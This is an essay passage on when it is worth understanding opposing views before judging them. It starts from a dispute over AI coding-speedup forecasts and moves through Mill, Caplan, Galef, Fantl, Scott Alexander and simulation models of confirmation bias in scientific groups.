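speedup after t months = 1 + (present speedup − 1) × 2^(t / d)

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making the companies' programmers twice as fast in August 2026, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. He also estimated that the amount of the speedup above 1 was doubling every 5 months. At that rate, growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. Anyone can check well before then whether the speedup is keeping pace.

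The speedup is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at a factor of 4 on average, while a study by the research group METR found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR warned was probably too low. Each side could easily prefer the measurement that suits it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position could influence how they test AI, and say they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future studies.

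## Is it always worth understanding a rival view before judging it?

The two camps in the dispute about AI needed many hours of conversation to work out where they disagreed, and nobody can spend that long on every view they reject. Some philosophers think people have no right to an opinion until they have heard the other side. Others think that people sometimes know enough to dismiss an argument they can't answer, and that a group may even benefit from stubborn members.

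### Mill's argument

The best-known argument for hearing the other side is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859): "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Such a person may have good reasons, but if they don't know the other side's, Mill thinks they have no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgment. He makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but not for science, where he says another explanation of the same facts is always possible, such as phlogiston instead of oxygen.

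Bayes' rule gives a reason to understand a rival view before judging it, because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on how probable the fact would be if the theory were false. A candle in a closed jar soon goes out. Someone who has learned only modern chemistry may take this as good evidence for oxygen, reasoning that the flame has used it up. But believers in phlogiston expected the same result, because they thought the air in the jar could absorb only so much phlogiston. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which only a person who knows both theories can see. The weight that metals gain when they burn is much better evidence for oxygen.

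Mill adds that people have to hear opposing arguments from opponents who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", not just from their own teachers. If an important truth has no opponents, he thinks someone should play devil's advocate. He also thinks people who never have to defend a belief gradually forget what it means. His example is Christians who sincerely say the poor are blessed but live by the customs of their class. By this argument, people need opponents partly to understand their own framework.

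The advice to suspend judgment goes too far. Most people who believe that the earth goes around the sun couldn't answer a well-prepared critic, yet they are right to believe it. Mill considers the objection that ordinary people may trust experts to have dealt with the difficulties. He replies that the experts must then know those difficulties in their most puzzling form, and that critics must be free to say when an answer is unsatisfactory. His reply is a good defense of free debate, but it doesn't show that everyone must study both sides. People can reasonably rely on others to have done so, although they then have less reason to be confident in their own arguments.

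### Does it count against a view if people understand it and reject it?

Caplan quoted Mill when he proposed the ideological Turing test, but went further. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the test, he says that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree with it, and more likely to be correct if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement.

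He would be right if understanding a view made people better at judging it and nothing else affected their judgment. Suppose people who understand a true view reject it 40% of the time, and people who understand a false one reject it 60% of the time. An observer who gave a view a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 40% after learning of one informed critic, and to below 2% after learning of ten who made up their minds independently.

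Real critics are seldom independent. Ten theologians from the same seminary may all be able to explain atheism and still reject it, but they chose the seminary because they already believed in God. Ten atheists who grew up in the church may be able to explain Christianity just as well, so the same inference would count against both views. The second half of Caplan's claim has a similar problem. In Cohen's example, Oxford and Harvard students mostly held opposite views of the same distinction, though presumably both groups could explain it. If a visitor to each university had assumed that understanding the distinction led students to the right view, the two visitors might have reached opposite conclusions.

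The test may also make one side look more ignorant than it is. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines people who want to ban cigarettes and people who want to tax them each posing as the other side. If many supporters of the ban are police officers with experience of interrogation, they will catch more impostors, and supporters of the tax will seem not to understand the case for a ban.

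A better way to test Caplan's idea would be to teach a view to randomly chosen people and see how many of them adopt it, compared with similar people who learned something else. Even then, a view might attract people for reasons other than its truth. If critics can say what evidence convinced them, examining that evidence is usually better than counting the critics.

### Does self-deception pay?

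Understanding a rival view can be unpleasant, and a person might be happier without it. In Mindscape's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, Galef says she has never heard an adequate defense of the claim that everyone is always better off seeing the truth. She argues only that most people would benefit from somewhat more truth and less self-deception than they have by default.

In *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, a review of Galef's book, the economist Arnold Kling lists the benefits she attributes to soldier mindset: it relieves discomfort, protects self-esteem, makes decisions less painful, and helps people get their way and make a good impression on their group. She thinks people overrate these benefits because human instincts evolved when most people were stuck with the life and social group they were born into. People today can more often learn a new skill or move away,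 so an accurate view of their situation is worth more to them.

She also thinks people can usually find comfort without deceiving themselves. She once spent a week arguing with herself about whether she owed a friend an apology. Then she worked out how she would apologize, found that she could bear to do it, and realized that she should. This approach helps when a person can do something about the bad news, but it will help less with an incurable illness.

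Her evidence that false confidence fails to persuade others is weaker. She cites a study of law students in a moot court who became convinced, after reading the case materials, that their assigned side was right. The most confident were less likely to win, perhaps because they hadn't prepared for rebuttals, but they may also have been weaker students. She also disputes the claim that founders need to be overconfident, noting that Jeff Bezos gave Amazon about a 30% chance of success and warned investors that they would probably lose their money. His example shows that a founder can succeed without certainty, but not whether the average founder would do better with less confidence.

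Kling's main objection is that while an individual may gain from questioning their own beliefs, a society that rewards loyalty and stifles dissent may be more likely to survive, at least up to a point. He suspects this is why soldier mindset is so hard to give up. Politics fits his explanation fairly well because, as Kahan pointed out, a citizen's political mistakes do them almost no harm. Galef's argument works best for decisions such as whether to change jobs, where the person who makes the mistake suffers from it.

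### Fantl's case for a closed mind

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness without appealing to comfort or loyalty. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, calls a person open-minded toward an argument if they are willing to become less confident when they have spent time on it, find every step compelling, and can't find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be willing to do this, for three reasons that build on one another:

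1. A person can know that something is true despite an argument against it that they can't fault. Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves have puzzled people for a very long time, but everyone still knows that things move. Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial matters, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy.
2. People should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink it.
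3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

So someone who knows that a conclusion is false knows that any argument for it is misleading, and should disregard the argument. Kripke's dogmatist reasons in much the same way. Fantl agrees with Harman that new evidence can destroy knowledge, but denies that an argument always does so just because the listener can't find the flaw in it.

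Failing to find a flaw in an argument should change a person's mind more if they are good at finding flaws. Suppose an expert and an amateur hear an argument for a conclusion that both are 99% sure is false. If the conclusion is true, the argument is sound and neither will find a flaw. If it is false, the expert has a 95% chance of finding the flaw and the amateur has a 10% chance. In 10,000 such cases, the conclusion is true in 100. The expert misses the flaw in 495 of the 9,900 false cases, so an expert who finds nothing should raise the probability of the conclusion from 1% to about 17%. The amateur misses it in 8,910 and should raise the probability only to about 1.1%.

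This fits Fantl's claim that amateurs should often be less moved than experts by an argument that looks flawless. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge. According to Fantl, one of Ballantyne's worries is that an amateur should respond as an expert would after finding no flaw. Fantl replies that the amateur can instead assume that an expert would find one. The calculation supports Fantl as long as no expert has looked for a flaw. If experts have looked and found none, the amateur should be worried too.

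But the amateur's answer changes slightly, whereas Fantl would have them disregard the argument completely. The difference hardly matters for a single argument, but someone who rounds every small change down to zero will never notice if a lot of independent evidence builds up.

A more obvious danger is that people often think they know things when they don't. Fantl answers that any sound advice can be misapplied. Pulling the trigger of an empty gun is safe, even though people have shot someone because they wrongly thought a gun was empty. He admits that his book gives little help in telling when one has knowledge. This is a serious gap, because someone who is wrong about vaccines has no check as simple as opening a gun to see whether it is loaded. The stronger their soldier mindset, the more certain they are likely to feel.

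Other philosophers define open-mindedness differently. Ballantyne suggests that continuing to think about an argument may be enough for open-mindedness. Fantl objects that he could study Zeno all his life without ever worrying that Zeno was right, which hardly seems open-minded. In *Open-mindedness as a Corrective Virtue*, Alsharif and Symons (2020) describe it as a disposition to resist the effects of confirmation bias and so evaluate arguments fairly. A historian who is certain that Oswald acted alone could have that disposition and use it to work out where a conspiracy theory goes wrong.

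Fantl's argument isn't a reason to avoid understanding a rival view. He says that people may engage with an argument closed-mindedly to persuade someone, satisfy their curiosity or understand the other person better. Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, we have good reason to engage with at least some of the people who hold them. Fantl agrees but finds it difficult to do honestly. If a friend believes in the QAnon conspiracy theory, Fantl can pretend to be open to it, which is deceptive, or admit that nothing will change his mind, in which case the friend may see no point in talking. He says some people are charming enough to admit this and still keep the conversation going, but he isn't one of them.

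### Epistemic learned helplessness

Fantl's argument starts from what a person knows, but someone who knows very little about a subject may have an even better reason to ignore clever arguments. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed catastrophes in the solar system. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. He decided he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what archaeology professors said.

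Under Bayes' rule, if false arguments convince someone as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their confidence in the conclusion. Alexander can roughly estimate from his own reading how often false arguments convince him. He mentions four theories about the origin of the story of Noah's Flood: the fall of Atlantis, a change in the earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, and giant waves from a meteor. If all four convinced him and no more than one can be right, then every false theory in the group convinced him, and there were at least three. Even if true theories always convince him, finding a theory convincing should raise his confidence in it only a little.

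He had to hear several rival views from people who believed them, as Mill recommended, to discover that he couldn't judge between them. Someone who has never tried this doesn't know whether they are gullible on a subject.

Alexander acknowledges that his advice has a drawback. People who refuse to believe anything that sounds strange are harder for swindlers, politicians and manipulative lovers to exploit, but they also keep whatever beliefs they grew up with, including astrology in circles where it sounds strange to say it doesn't work. Alexander thinks people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. He mostly limits his own refusal to be persuaded to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

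Understanding a rival view also takes time. The effort is worth it when it has a fair chance of changing a decision and a wrong decision would have serious consequences. For most people, most disputes about the Bronze Age meet neither condition. Alexander did not want to spend thirty years learning enough about the ancient Near East to judge Velikovsky for himself, and nothing he was likely to do depended on the answer. A patient choosing between two treatments has much more reason to learn why doctors disagree.

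People can also reduce the risk of manipulation without refusing to listen. They can ask a specialist about the argument, wait a few weeks before acting on it, or decide beforehand how much to let an argument they can't check change their views. Galef advises choosing opponents who are likable and reasonable and share some of your values, since they are easier to learn from. This conflicts a little with Mill's advice, because an opponent who shares your values may also be the one whose reasons are least typical of the other side.

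### What stubborn people do for a group

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that confirmation bias should be understood in terms of groups, rather than what is best for one person, which has been the question so far. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, summarize their view that the bias may have evolved because it helps groups reason. Each person looks for arguments for their own side, and disagreement forces them to find good ones. The group can then compare the results, so two biased people share the work that one unbiased person would have to do alone.

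This works only if people judge other people's arguments better than their own, and the evidence for that is mixed. An hour of opposing arguments did little to bring the debaters in Schwardmann et al.'s study closer together, but they were trying to win. People who have to agree on a plan by the end of the day may listen more carefully.

Stubborn people may also help by continuing to test an idea that everyone else has given up. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Palmer's study was careful, but his stain doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, went on treating ulcers with antibiotics, apparently with success, and the authorities fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry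 Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers. It was sensible for each researcher to trust Palmer's result, but as a group they lost more than twenty years.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used the ulcer case to explain why he builds models of scientific communities. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), he found that simulated scientists can be more reliable as a group when they know less about one another's results, though they take longer to agree. If everyone sees every result, a few misleading ones can turn the whole community against the better theory, and then nobody tests it any more.

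### A model with two slot machines

Gabriel and O'Connor use a similar model to study how confirmation bias affects a group. Their simulated people, or agents, choose between two slot machines, which stand for two theories or treatments. Machine A pays out 49.9% of the time and machine B 50%, but the agents don't know this.

Each agent keeps a count of the successes and failures it has learned about for each machine, starting with a few random ones, and estimates a machine's payoff as successes divided by total plays. In every round:

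1. Each agent plays the machine it currently thinks is better 1,000 times.
2. Everyone shares their results.
3. Each agent adds its own results to its counts, and decides whether to accept each of the others' results.

Step 3 is where bias enters. An agent calculates λ, the probability it would have given to a result before seeing it, and accepts the result with probability

P(accept) = λ^t

Here t is the strength of the bias. If t is 0, agents accept every result. As t rises, they reject more results, especially surprising ones. An agent that gave a result a 10% chance accepts it 56% of the time when t is 0.25, but 18% of the time when t is 0.75.

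The problem is hard because B produces only one more success than A in every 1,000 plays on average, while luck typically changes the count by about 16. Early results therefore often mislead agents. The group gets the right answer if all the agents settle on B, but if they all come to prefer A, nobody plays B again and the group can never discover its mistake.

Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with t between 0 and 0.75. The stronger the bias, the more often groups settled on B. Biased agents who preferred B needed more poor results before they gave it up, so the group kept collecting data about both machines. Groups with stronger bias also took much longer to agree. Without bias, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds, while at the strongest setting a few still had not agreed after 30,000.

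Biased agents in this model reject most of the results they hear, even most of those that fit their beliefs. An experienced agent that expects 500 successes gives exactly 500 only about a 2.5% chance, because so many other totals are possible. At a t of 0.5, it accepts that result only about 16% of the time, compared with about 6% for a surprising total of 530. Some of the benefit may therefore come from accepting less evidence overall rather than from favoring agreeable evidence. But Gabriel and O'Connor got a similar result when agents considered only which machine the data favored, so bias itself probably helps too.

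### When stubbornness does harm

Bias helps in this model only if agents sometimes accept unwelcome results. When Gabriel and O'Connor had them reject every result below a certain probability, some groups split permanently. Agents who preferred A never accepted the evidence that would have changed their minds, no matter how much of it the others collected. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, point out that other ways of keeping scientists from agreeing too soon can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. A group that must act quickly may do better with less bias and a slightly higher risk of choosing the worse option.

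Combining several sources of stubbornness is also risky. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman concludes that a group can benefit from limited information or from members with extreme initial beliefs. When both are present, disagreement lasts too long and the group does worse than with either alone. In a later talk, Zollman described biased communities that outperform unbiased ones but can do terribly after a small change in who talks to whom.

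Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, found that the advantage of communicating less disappears under many model settings, and they call communicating less "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether their result applies to real groups. The models show that individual bias can make a group more accurate, which many people would have thought impossible, but they aren't a guide to how stubborn the members of a particular laboratory should be.

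They also don't show that anyone has to be biased. The agents in Gabriel and O'Connor's model always play the machine they think is better, so only a mistaken or stubborn agent keeps testing the unpopular one. Real scientists can work on a theory they think will probably fail, because it would be important if it succeeded, and funders can pay them to do so.

One person can also keep two theories in mind. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates agents who hold both the phlogiston and the oxygen theory and assign a probability to each. In one experiment, half of the agents observed how much gas a burning substance takes up, and half observed how its weight changes. When they told one another only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the weight observers came to favor oxygen. When they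 also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen, which fit the simulated world better. So people who disagree may need to share both the content of their theories and how strongly the evidence has led them to favor each one.

### Arguing in public and judging in private

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that trying to confirm a conclusion chosen in advance can make science as a whole more reliable, even when it impairs the scientist's own thinking. It would be better if a person could give the group the benefit of a stubborn advocate without being fooled by their own arguments, and perhaps this is possible.

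The law students in Galef's example and the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study came to believe in the sides they were assigned. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, this effect was weaker when people read the information before learning their side. An advocate can therefore read the evidence and write down a probability before preparing a case. This won't stop their opinion from drifting, but it will help them notice the drift and ask whether any new evidence justifies it.

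Reporting your evidence separately from your conclusion also helps. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes people who each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The first three say "red". You are fourth, and you drew two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so red is still the better guess, and you say "red" as well. Everyone after you reasons the same way, so nobody finds out even if most of the later draws are blue. In experiments, people sometimes ignore the earlier announcements and go by their own marbles, which gives those after them useful information.

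But you don't have to choose between helping the group and being right. If the rules allow it, you can say, "I drew two blue and one red, but I still think red is more likely." Similarly, a scientist can defend an unpopular theory as well as possible while saying they give it a 20% chance of being true. Admitting doubt may make the defense less stirring. Such honesty matters less in court, where everyone knows that the lawyer is paid to take one side and that another lawyer will answer. But if you argue a case at dinner without mentioning your doubts, your friends may end up more certain than you are.
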